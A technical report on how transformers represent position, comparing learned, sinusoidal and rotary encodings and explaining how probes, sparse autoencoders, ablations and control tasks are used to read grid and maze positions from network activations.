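# Reading Position from a Neural Network's Activations, and How Positional Encodings Shape Spatial Reasoning

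## Background: how a network is told where things are

Positional information is whatever allows a neural network to treat a thing in one place differently from the same thing in another place. A maze solver needs it to distinguish the cell above from the cell to the right, and an image classifier needs it to distinguish a wheel under a car from a wheel on its roof. Designers may add a positional signal to the input, or the network may derive position from the input's own arrangement. Either way, the information is carried by activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers can record activations, try to predict a row or a column from them, and alter them to see whether the network's output changes.

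Most of the networks in this report are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation and that most large language models now use. Transformers are unusual in that their central operation, attention, ignores the order of its inputs unless the design adds information about order.

### Attention without order

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words in a text, square patches in an image, or cells in a grid. A trained table converts each token into a vector, which is 512 numbers long in the original model. The transformer then keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of the layers' outputs, apart from some rescaling.

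The updates come from two kinds of component. A feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately, with the same weights for all of them. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector xᵢ by three trained matrices to produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then compares every query with every key. The whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how strongly token i should draw on token j, the softmax converts the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each is an attention head.

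In this formula, i and j are just labels. The score depends only on the contents of the two vectors, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the scores in the same way. Each token still averages the same values with the same weights, so its output is the same vector in a new place. The feed-forward network preserves this because it processes each token separately. The next layer therefore receives a shuffled copy of its original input, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument to all layers by induction. This property is called permutation equivariance.

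Suppose a network without positional encodings receives a maze as one token per cell, each either "wall" or "open". All open cells start with the same vector, so they have the same query and the same attention weights, and their vectors remain identical after every layer. Training therefore cannot make the network mark one open cell as part of the path and another as a dead end.

Language models that produce text one token at a time partly escape this. They use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the scores for later tokens to −∞ before the softmax. The first token can then draw on one vector and the fifth on five, and shuffling the tokens changes which vectors each one can draw on. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. Causal transformers can learn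 position without a positional encoding.

### Encodings that add a vector

The most direct remedy is to add to each token something that depends on its place. A model with a learned absolute encoding keeps a second table, with one trainable vector pᵢ for each position i, and adds it once, before the first layer:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + pᵢ

BERT and the early GPT models use a learned table of position vectors, and *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the default for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use each patch as a token. The table adds few parameters. In a maze solver trained in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), it holds 512 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 262,144 of some 19 million parameters. But it has no entry beyond its last position, and nothing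 in its design makes the vectors for neighbouring positions similar, so any similarity has to come from training.

Vaswani and colleagues mainly used a fixed formula, the sinusoidal encoding. For position p and the t-th pair of dimensions in a vector of length d, it is

PE(p, 2t) = sin(p / 10000^(2t/d))

PE(p, 2t+1) = cos(p / 10000^(2t/d))

Each pair of dimensions behaves like a clock hand with its own speed. The fastest hand completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens (2π), and the slowest approaches one turn in about 63,000. Fast hands separate neighbours and slow ones separate distant regions of the sequence. If ω is the speed of one hand, the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum give

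sin ω(p+k) = cos ωk · sin ωp + sin ωk · cos ωp

cos ω(p+k) = cos ωk · cos ωp − sin ωk · sin ωp

The coefficients depend on the step k but not on the position p, so for a given k, one fixed matrix turns the code of any position into the code of the position k steps later. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative distance. When they tried learned vectors instead, translation quality was nearly identical. They kept the sinusoids because a formula, unlike a table of learned vectors, also gives values for sequences longer than those in training. A two-dimensional version for images computes some of the code's dimensions from the column and the others from the row.

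With either encoding, position and content share one vector from the first layer on. If M is the product of the query and key matrices, the score between tokens i and j (leaving out the scaling) becomes

(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ + xᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMxⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

and absolute position enters three of the four terms. Since the model adds the signal only once, it may also fade on the way up, a weakness that *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) points out. A relative position bias avoids the problem by leaving the vectors alone: at every layer it adds a trained number to each attention weight or score, with one such number for every possible offset between two tokens.

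### Rotary encoding

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) encodes position by rotating vectors instead of adding to them. This rotary encoding, or RoPE, has since become a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

Take a query with only two numbers, so that it is an arrow in a plane. Rotary encoding turns the query at position m by the angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ. A real query is longer, and the method splits it into pairs, each with its own plane and its own speed θₜ = 10000^(−2t/d), where d is now the length of one head's query. Let R(m) be the matrix that performs all these turns for position m. Transposing a rotation reverses it, and turns within one plane add up, so R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n−m). It follows that

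(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(m)ᵀ R(n) k

= qᵀ R(n−m) k

The score depends on the two positions only through their offset, n−m. If each position adds a turn of 30°, for example, a query at position 5 turns by 150° and a key at position 8 by 240°. At positions 50 and 53, they turn by 1,500° and 1,590°. The angle between them changes by 90° in both cases, so the same query and key get the same score.

For reading position from activations, where an encoding is applied matters as much as its algebra. A learned encoding adds position to the residual stream, while rotary encoding acts only on the queries and keys at every layer and leaves the stream unmodified. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) still finds traces of absolute position in the attention of rotary models, which arise partly from the causal mask.

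The extension to two dimensions is short. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 exposition by a group of AI researchers, splits each query and key in half and rotates one half according to the first coordinate and the other according to the second. For a query in row r and column c, and a key in row r′ and column c′, the score is

qʳ · R(r′−r) kʳ + qᶜ · R(c′−c) kᶜ

where the superscripts mark the half that belongs to rows and the half that belongs to columns. The smallest possible version, which *Denoising Autoregressive Representation Learning* (2024) spells out for image patches, has four numbers per query: one plane turns with the horizontal coordinate and one with the vertical. Heo and colleagues call the scheme axial. In their version the constant 10000 shrinks to 100, because a coordinate along one side of an image runs only to about the square root of the number of patches.

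With axial rotation, a head can favour the row above, the column to the left, or the cell where the two cross, but it cannot favour a whole diagonal by position alone. This is because, for given contents, the score is a function of the row offset plus a function of the column offset, and the exponential inside the softmax turns that sum into a product. Heo and colleagues therefore rotate every plane by a mixture, θʳr + θᶜc, and train both speeds, which increases the parameter count of a standard vision transformer by about 0.01%. When they rebuilt a spatial pattern from the available frequencies alone, the axial set left streaks along the axes and the mixed set produced a sharper location. This result shows what the frequencies can express, but a task that never requires diagonals might not benefit.

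### A place in the sequence and a place on the grid

All the formulas for a single index p, m or n take for granted that the index is the position that matters. For text it mostly is. A grid, however, has to become a sequence before a transformer can process it, usually row by row, and a cell then has two positions: its sequence index and its grid position. Here is a 3×3 grid with the index of each cell, counting rows, columns and indices from zero:

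| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| row 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| row 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In a three-column grid numbered row by row from 0, the cells (1,2) and (2,2), written as row and column, touch but have indices 5 and 8. The cells (0,2) and (1,0) are on opposite sides of the grid but have indices 2 and 3. An encoding built on the index therefore places the second pair closer together than the first.

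The index of a cell in a 3×3 grid still determines its position, since the row is the index divided by 3, rounded down, and the column is the remainder. A network that always receives 3×3 grids could learn that an offset of 3 means "one cell down", and a learned table could arrange its nine vectors like the grid. This rule fails when the width changes. On a grid four cells wide, an offset of 3 leads from (0,0) to (0,3), at the far end of the same row, and from (0,1) to (1,0), diagonally down and to the left.

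In *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a puzzle similar to a small sudoku. Each symbol may appear only once in each row and column of a 4×4 grid, and the network must fill in one marked cell. The transformer receives the grid as a sequence of 16 tokens. A one-dimensional sinusoidal encoding gives the wrong distances between these tokens, whereas a sinusoidal encoding computed from row and column preserves their distances in the grid. The choice of encoding also affects how many puzzles the network solves.

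### Two ways to write down a maze

Researchers commonly give mazes to networks in two formats, and sequence index plays a different role in each. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts a maze from one format to the other.

The first format is a picture, which the library produces as a height × width × 3 array with a colour for every point. A transformer can take such a picture row by row, with one token per cell. This is the flattened grid again, in which the token carries the cell's contents and the position must come from the encoding. Language models receive a similar picture as text. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each row is a list of characters, with a hash sign for a wall, a dot for an open cell, and S and E for start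 and end. Quotation marks and commas separate the characters, so a cell's index also depends on how the model's tokenizer splits the punctuation.

The second format is a list of connections between named cells. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, another cell and a semicolon. The start, the target and, in training, the solution path follow the list. The library shuffles the connections by default. In one of its examples, for a 5×5 maze, the first connection is (0,0)–(1,0) and the eighth is (0,0)–(0,1). If the list's opening marker has index 0, the corner cell (0,0) occurs at indices 1 and 29, and another shuffle would put it elsewhere. A cell appears once for every open passage it has, so no single token in the list stands for the cell.

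Sequence index thus carries no information about a cell's location in this format; only the cell's name identifies it. In the library's main scheme every cell has its own token, and to an untrained network the tokens for (0,1) and (0,2) are unrelated. The network can learn that two cells are neighbours only from the connections that join them in some of the training mazes. An alternative scheme writes a cell as two tokens, one for the row and one for the column, so cells in the same row share a token. Both schemes still need the index to show which two cells belong to each connection. The transformers in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) and those of Spies and colleagues were trained on shuffled lists of this kind, with one token per cell.

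The format of a maze can greatly affect how well a trained model solves it. Li and colleagues gave language models mazes as connection lists and as character grids, 50 for each size, and asked for the path. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes as connection lists and 34% as character grids. This gap can't be attributed to positional encoding, because the two formats also represent walls differently and the model may be more familiar with one than the other. But the gap does rule out the idea that the model converts both formats into one reliable internal map and uses it to plan.

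### Position in a vector and position in a slot

A network can also represent an object's position by which of its activations are high, without a separate code for place. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, arrange their activations in feature maps. A feature map has a grid of slots for each channel, and the network computes every slot in a channel's grid by applying the same small filter to the corresponding patch of the layer's input. For example, a channel that responds to the exit of a maze might have a value of 0.9 in the slot over the exit and near zero in all others. If the exit moves, the 0.9 moves to the slot over its new location.

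A transformer that solves the shuffled connection list, by contrast, has to represent position in the values of its vectors, so the vector for (0,1) must have different values from the vector for (0,2). A transformer with one token per cell falls between these two cases. It has one residual stream per cell, and a researcher can see which stream belongs to which cell, but attention can use that arrangement only through a positional encoding or a mask.

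The meaning of a successful readout depends on how much of the feature map the program is given. With the whole map, a very simple program can find the exit by looking for the largest number, so its success tells us little about the network. A program given only one slot's channels can succeed only if their values vary with position.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read a quantity from a network's activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict that quantity while the network stays frozen. A linear probe for a cell's row has the form row ≈ w·x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are the trained parameters. A probe's score means little without a baseline. For example, Ruscio and colleagues probed three language models for which of four topics a text was about, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. In one model, probes on the tokens that received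 the most attention reached only about 22%.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a named quantity in advance. It is a model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set:

f = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Bf + b

The vector f has more entries than x, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises the error between x̂ and x plus a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. The researcher then examines when each feature is active. Spies and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer of their maze solvers, and confirmed that the solvers behaved the same when x̂ replaced x.

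Ablation is the bluntest way to change activations. Researchers remove a component, a direction or a feature and measure what changes. To remove a direction u of length one from an activation vector x, they replace x with x − (x·u)u. Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicts a token's position. In a separate test, they switched off whole attention heads, with an equal number of random heads as a control. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on one maze but replace a chosen activation with the matching one from a run on another maze. If the output shifts towards the second maze's answer, the activation carried something the answer depends on. In a variant, Spies and colleagues replaced the activation with an average over many mazes that lack a particular connection.

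These methods test two different properties. Position is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations better than suitable baselines. It is used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the expected way. For example, changing the encoded row from 2 to 3, and nothing else, should move the answer down a row. Position can be decodable without being used. A model with a learned encoding has pᵢ in its residual stream from the start, so a probe may well recover the sequence index there even if no later weight responds to it. A world model must be used as well as decodable, because the term refers to an internal representation that preserves the structure of the environment and also affects what the network does.

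A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The network may not use the information, or the probe may have found a direction that is only correlated with the one later layers use. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to steer maze transformers along probe directions had failed, but that altering features from their autoencoders did change the paths. For models with learned encodings, they attribute the earlier failures to a representation that spreads each connection over two features, so steering along one direction disturbs both.

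## How to read position out of activations

The easiest place to look for position is in the network's weights. If the model has a learned absolute encoding, a researcher can examine its table of position vectors without running the model on any input. The next step is to use a probe, which requires choosing what to predict, which layer to read, how to divide the data and how to score the result. A poor choice on any of these can produce a high score that has little to do with how the network represents space.

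### GPT-2's position table

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned a position table with 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each position. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these rows vary most. Three directions account for 90% of the variance, and along them the rows form a helix, with successive positions circling an axis while moving along it.

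On a helix, the same rotation and shift takes any position to the one k steps later, much as a single matrix does for the sinusoidal encoding. This would help the model attend by relative distance. But a straight line has the same property, and Yedidia leaves open why training produces a helix. Readers of the post suggested that the reason may be that GPT-2 rescales its vectors inside every layer, which would erase much of a code based on length alone.

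The pattern is also irregular, so a probe trained on the middle of the sequence could fail at the start, or on another GPT-2 model. Positions 0 and 1023 are outliers, and in OpenAI's models the first hundred or so positions are spaced further apart and lie partly along other directions. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted have a clear helix, but GPT-2 XL does not.

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, used linear regression to predict each position's index from its vector in the table. With 512 positions and 768 numbers per vector, a linear fit could match any labels exactly on the data used for fitting, so they tested each fit on held-out positions. The mean error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT (the last two are language models without a causal mask). Nonlinear probes overfitted and did worse.

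BERT's position embedding table holds rough position, but not enough to tell neighbours apart. Predicting position from the table gives about a quarter of the mean error of always guessing the middle of 512 positions, which is 128. Wang and Chen's conclusion that the table does not capture absolute position therefore needs qualifying.

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on the input to GPT-2's first layer. Every activation there is exactly one token vector plus one position vector, so they know in advance which parts an autoencoder should separate. To find positional features, they average each feature's activation over all tokens at each position and look for features with a high peak. One autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on the first 128 positions of GPT-2 small, had only about 50 positional features. Most of them respond to a stretch of neighbouring positions, while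 the first few positions have features of their own. Hardly any respond to both position and token. Beyond position 128, the positional features activate in the wrong places and some token features respond to the wrong tokens, so the labels on these features hold only for the positions used in training.

Attention mixes position with content in later layers, but the two can still be largely separated. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits activations into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on context. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama-2, the positional part lies on a smooth, low-dimensional curve and is nearly orthogonal to the context part, although this structure can collapse in the last few layers.

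A rotary model has no table of position embeddings to inspect, so the natural substitute is to run the model and average its activations at each position. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) does this for GPT-2, which has such a table, and for LLaMA, which is rotary. GPT-2's positional pattern is visible in every pair of the first six principal directions, whereas LLaMA's fades after the first few.

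### Choosing a target and a baseline

All of this concerns the sequence index. For a maze the interesting target is usually the grid position, which a probe can predict as an exact cell, as a row and a column, or as a pair of numerical coordinates. On a 7×7 grid where every cell is equally common, a guesser without access to the activations would score as follows:

| Target | Probe's output | Score without activations |
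|---|---|---|
| Exact cell | one of 49 labels | 2.0% correct |
| Row (or column) | one of 7 labels | 14.3% correct |
| Row as a number | any number | mean error of 1.71 rows |

The last figure is the mean error from always guessing the middle row. If all seven rows are equally common, the errors of 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 rows average 12/7 ≈ 1.71. Real targets are seldom this evenly distributed. If 40% of the exits are in the bottom row, a probe for the exit's row can reach 40% accuracy by always predicting "bottom", so its accuracy should be compared with 40% rather than 14.3%.

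The targets also test different things. A probe that classifies the exact cell needs only 49 groups of activations it can separate, and these groups may lie anywhere relative to one another. A linear probe that predicts the row as a number needs the activations to fall in row order along some direction, which is closer to what one would call a map. But linear regression can miss an orderly code. If a network represented the seven rows as points around a circle, a probe that classified activations into seven rows could succeed where a linear probe for the row number failed.

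Accuracy suits labels, and the mean error in rows suits coordinates because it has a unit. Many papers report R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true coordinate, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A constant guess at the mean gives 0 and a perfect prediction gives 1. The scale flatters coarse maps. Row numbers on a 7×7 grid have a variance of 4, so an R² of 0.86 means a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(0.14 × 4) ≈ 0.75 rows. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the prediction gives the right row only about half the time for rows away from the edge. An R² of 0.9977 means a typical error of about 0.1 rows, and rounding is then almost always right.

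### Layer, probe and split

The right layer to probe depends on the target, so researchers usually probe every layer, including the input. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* examines a GPT model trained on moves of the board game Othello and finds fixed properties, such as the board's edges, in early layers and the changing tiles in deeper ones.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, applied the same approach to a vision transformer trained only to classify images. The network cuts each image into 196 patches. A probe predicted the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in each patch of a set of indoor photographs, using only that patch's 768 numbers. The linear probe's mean error was 1.13 metres at the input, 0.89 at layer 4, 0.875 at layers 5 and 8, and 0.99 at the last layer. Because the errors at layers 5 and 8 are the same to four decimal places, the curve supports a broad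 optimum in the middle of the network better than a peak at a particular layer. Sanghavi places the peak in depth accuracy at layer 8, two or three layers after the peak for visible edges, and bases a spatial hierarchy on that delay.

A linear probe is a sensible starting point because it needs few examples and, if it succeeds, shows that later layers could read the same quantity with a single matrix multiplication. A small nonlinear probe can then check for information that the linear one misses. In Sanghavi's study, the nonlinear probe had about 197,000 parameters and the linear probe had 769, but the nonlinear probe predicted depth less accurately, with a best error of 0.92 metres, probably because it overfitted.

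All activations from the same maze or image should go into either the training data or the test data. A 7×7 maze yields 49 activations that share the same walls and target. If these are split between training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising the maze. Consecutive video frames carry the same risk because they are nearly identical.

Splitting the data by maze still leaves every grid cell in both the training and test sets, so it tests whether the probe can read a location when the maze's contents change. Holding out cells is a harder test. For example, a researcher could fit a coordinate probe on 40 cells and test it on the other nine. The probe will succeed only if the activations for the unseen cells follow the same mapping to coordinates as those for the other 40. Wang and Chen's regression also held out positions, but in a sequence rather than a grid.

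### Controls and the errors they catch

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples, train the probe again and test it in the same way. The new score is the real chance level for that data set, and it exposes an optimistic baseline such as the 14.3% above. On the data used for fitting, a high score with shuffled labels shows how much the probe can simply memorise. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which looks for geography in language models, repeats the shuffle ten times and reports the fraction of the control's error that the real probe removes:

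error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

A probe with a mean error of 0.4 rows, against 1.71 for the control, would score 0.77.

Shuffling breaks every link between an input and its label, so it can't detect whether a probe succeeds by memorising which label goes with each input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control that tests for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe can map to "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

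Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its real accuracy minus its control accuracy, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same formula. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have learned nearly any labelling.

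The equivalent for a grid is to give each of the 49 cells a random "row" from 0 to 6 and use the same assignment in every maze. If a probe correctly predicts 99% of the true rows and 97% of the random ones, the activations identify the cell, but the 99% is not evidence that the network has a code for rows.

A related control holds location fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will lead to success. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state occurs. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the real labels only among states at the same place in the chain. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control. In a maze, shuffling wall labels only among examples of the same cell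 would show whether a probe for walls detects more than how often each cell has a wall.

Selectivity can depend on the activations as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. When activations make each word easy to recognise, even a weak probe can attach a random label to it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, even though other tests had suggested that the method could learn very little. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), which they think may reflect easier access to word identity. In a maze model, a high control score might come from a powerful probe or from activations that make each cell easy to identify.

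Limiting the probe's capacity helps show whether it is reading position from the activations or computing it. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real parts of speech fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, but accuracy on randomly assigned ones fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help. It is sensible to report the score for several probe sizes, because if position appears only with the largest, the probe may be computing it.

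Researchers use random weights to avoid a different error, crediting training with something the architecture supplies. They fit the same probes to an untrained network with the same architecture. An untrained transformer still adds its positional encoding and passes on much of its input, so its score is often well above chance. In Sanghavi's study, probes on an untrained network had a best error of about 1.07 metres, which is better than always guessing the average depth. The trained network's error of 0.875 metres is about 18% below that baseline (Sanghavi gives 23%), a real but modest gain.

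Sanghavi suggests that the untrained network's advantage over a constant guess likely comes from the positional encoding. The bottom of an indoor photograph tends to show nearby floor, so a patch's height in the image predicts its depth. Removing the encoding and probing again would test this directly. If the explanation is right, most of the advantage should disappear.

This control is harder to interpret in a trained network. Deleting the encoding after training gives the later layers inputs unlike any they were trained on, and they may fail for that reason alone. Training a second network without the encoding avoids this problem, but that network may get position information from another source, such as the causal mask. Shuffling an image's patches instead moves the contents and leaves the encoding in place.

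### How much of the memory the probe sees

How much of the activations a probe can read matters as much as the probe's size. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) studies FloWM, a video-prediction model whose memory is a map of the floor, with 33×33 cells centred on a moving camera. The memory contains five copies of this map, each of which shifts at its own built-in velocity, and every cell of every copy holds 256 numbers. FloWM first receives 70 frames of coloured blocks sliding around a room, then continues for 70 steps with only the camera's movements as input. At each of these 70 later steps, a probe has to predict the exact cell of every block, and a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

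The single-cell probe applies the same linear map to each cell's activations separately, using 1,282 parameters for each colour of block. It can find a block only if a linear map can detect it from the activations of the block's own cell. The convolutional probe takes the entire grid as input and has 7.06 million parameters per colour, more than half as many as FloWM.

| Blocks | Single-cell probe | Convolutional probe |
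|---|---|---|
| Inside the camera's view | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Outside the camera's view | 66.1% | 88.6% |

For blocks in view, the position is clearly in the right cell, but for blocks out of view, about a quarter of the convolutional probe's correct answers depend on information that the smaller probe cannot extract. That information must be in the memory, because the probe has no other source. It might be in neighbouring cells, for example if the trace of a block spread or drifted while the block was out of sight, or it might be in the right cell but in a nonlinear form. McMillen and Yilmaz point out that their comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the probes differ in both reach and capacity. Testing a linear probe with access to a 3×3 neighbourhood and a nonlinear probe confined to a single cell would help separate them.

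The choice of probe also changes how FloWM compares with a conventional tracker. McMillen and Yilmaz tested it against one that stores each block's position as numbers and receives nearly exact positions from the simulator. That tracker finds 90.8% of the blocks that are out of view. FloWM scores about 2 points lower with the convolutional probe and about 25 points lower with the single-cell probe. Both results are correct, but the first measures what a large network can infer from the whole memory, while the second measures what each cell holds in a simple form.

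### A token that names its own cell

In shuffled connection lists with one token per cell, a cell's own position is the easiest target to predict from its token, and the least informative. For example, a probe trained on input activations to predict "row 2" from the token for (2,5) will succeed almost perfectly, even on new mazes, because the same 49 token vectors occur in every maze and the probe has learned a lookup table from token to row. The probe would work just as well on an untrained network, since its token vectors are random but distinct.

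This is nearly unavoidable because a linear fit on 49 token vectors of 512 numbers each can generally match any 49 labels exactly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also warn in *From Kepler to Newton* that a probe can fit even random vectors when they have more dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The risk is greatest near the input. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million autoencoder features in five models, finds that features for a single vocabulary item concentrate in layer 0. The token's identity can persist in the residual stream after that, so probing a deeper layer does not rule out the problem.

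Training the probe on random cell labels, or testing it on held-out cells, will show whether it has only learned a lookup table. A better experiment reads the activations at a token that does not name the answer. If a probe can predict the target's row from the activations at the semicolon that ends an unrelated connection, attention must have carried the information there.

Token vectors can still contain a map if training has moved the vectors of neighbouring places closer together. Liu and colleagues looked for one in a transformer that Vafa and others had trained in 2025 to predict the motion of planets. That model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and each bin is a token with its own vector of 768 numbers. Here the tokens far outnumber the dimensions, so a linear fit does not automatically score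 highly. With 7,000 random vectors of this length, it would reach an R² of only about 0.11 on its own training data.

The trained vectors gave an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates. Liu and colleagues call the map poor, although that score would count as a success in many studies. They do so because a circular orbit projected through the map breaks up into four clouds, one for each quadrant, with little order inside them. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, and a model can hardly compute a force from coordinates this imprecise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better nonlinear map might exist, but they also show that other training conditions can produce a good linear one.

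They found those conditions with a simpler task, the prediction of points on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained variance followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

so halving the number of bins removes about 60% of it, and doubling the data about 55%. Longer vectors stopped helping at about eight dimensions. The gains from data slowed at larger scales, and reducing the vocabulary was the most effective change. This bears on mazes too: a model with one token per cell has to learn a larger vocabulary as the grid grows, and each cell then appears in fewer of its training examples.

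### A near-linear code, and what its probe missed

LeWorldModel, a network that compresses each video frame into 192 numbers and predicts how they will change, contains a much better map. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt the network and retrained it on a simple environment in which a point moves between two rooms joined by a door. A ridge probe, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, recovered the point's position from the 192 numbers with an R² of 0.9977, and a two-layer network reached 0.9994. No token names the position, so the encoder has to extract it from the image's pixels. Singh calls the code near-linear because the gap between the probes is small, though the two-layer network explained about three quarters of the variance that the ridge probe missed.

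Singh fitted the probe on 80% of 4,000 frames and tested it on the other 20%. Splitting by episode instead of by frame would have been stricter. The probing protocol also affected the scores. During training, quick probes on fewer samples scored 0.992 to 0.997 for one version of the network and 0.931 to 0.953 for another, which looked like a real difference in quality. On identical frames and with the same protocol, the versions differed by 0.0006. Comparing R² between papers that probe in different ways is therefore risky.

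After Singh corrected how the training code supplied the point's actions and scaled its inputs, the error in predicting the next state was 36 times lower. Position remained as easy to decode as before, because the probe measured the encoder and the fault was in the predictor's inputs.

The position probe missed a second failure because Singh tested it on real frames. For three training runs, Singh evaluated the network's planning in a simplified 32×32-pixel copy of the environment, which looked almost the same to a person. The encoder placed the copy's frames about 25 times further from the real data than neighbouring real frames are from each other, and planning did worse than random movement. The probe's R² was 0.99 throughout. When a study probes a network on one set of mazes and measures its success on another, it should also run the probe on the second set.

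## Position the network works out for itself

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about position, but not where that information came from. Besides the positional encoding, which is the obvious source, a network can get position from its causal mask, landmarks in the input such as line breaks, or the edges of an image.

### Language models without an encoding

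In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal language models with no positional encoding and compared them with models that used a learned encoding, a sinusoidal encoding or ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. A 2019 study they cite had already found that language models for speech recognition did better without sinusoidal encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues added a search for positional information inside the models.

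Among the largest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, the one without a positional encoding had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a learned encoding, 12.93 for sinusoids and 12.51 for ALiBi. (Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.) The model without an encoding was slightly worse in every comparison, and the gap was wider for small models. It trailed ALiBi by 2.21 points at 125 million parameters and by 0.59 at 1.3 billion.

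After each layer, a separate two-layer probe predicted a token's index out of 1,024 possibilities. At the first layer of the model without a positional encoding, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers the activations contained clear information about position, and by the middle of the network the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the model with a learned encoding. The first-layer result also indicates that the probe wasn't computing the index by itself, since it would then have succeeded at that layer too. In the final layers, position became harder to read in all four models.

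The causal mask is the likely source, because nothing else in these networks treats tokens differently according to their place. Haviv and colleagues tested this with masked language models, which fill in missing words and let every token attend to every other. Without an encoding, the perplexity was 147.18, whereas all three models with an encoding had a perplexity of about 4. (Models without an encoding also do badly on a flattened grid, which a later section takes up.)

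Haviv and colleagues tested whether the causal model without positional encodings depends on token order by picking one token in each of 100 texts and shuffling all the tokens before it. The average loss on the chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11. In a network with a single attention layer, the loss would not change as long as the token just before the chosen one stayed in place, because attention at that token would still average the same values with the same weights. From the second layer on, order matters because each earlier token's vector already depends on which tokens came before it.

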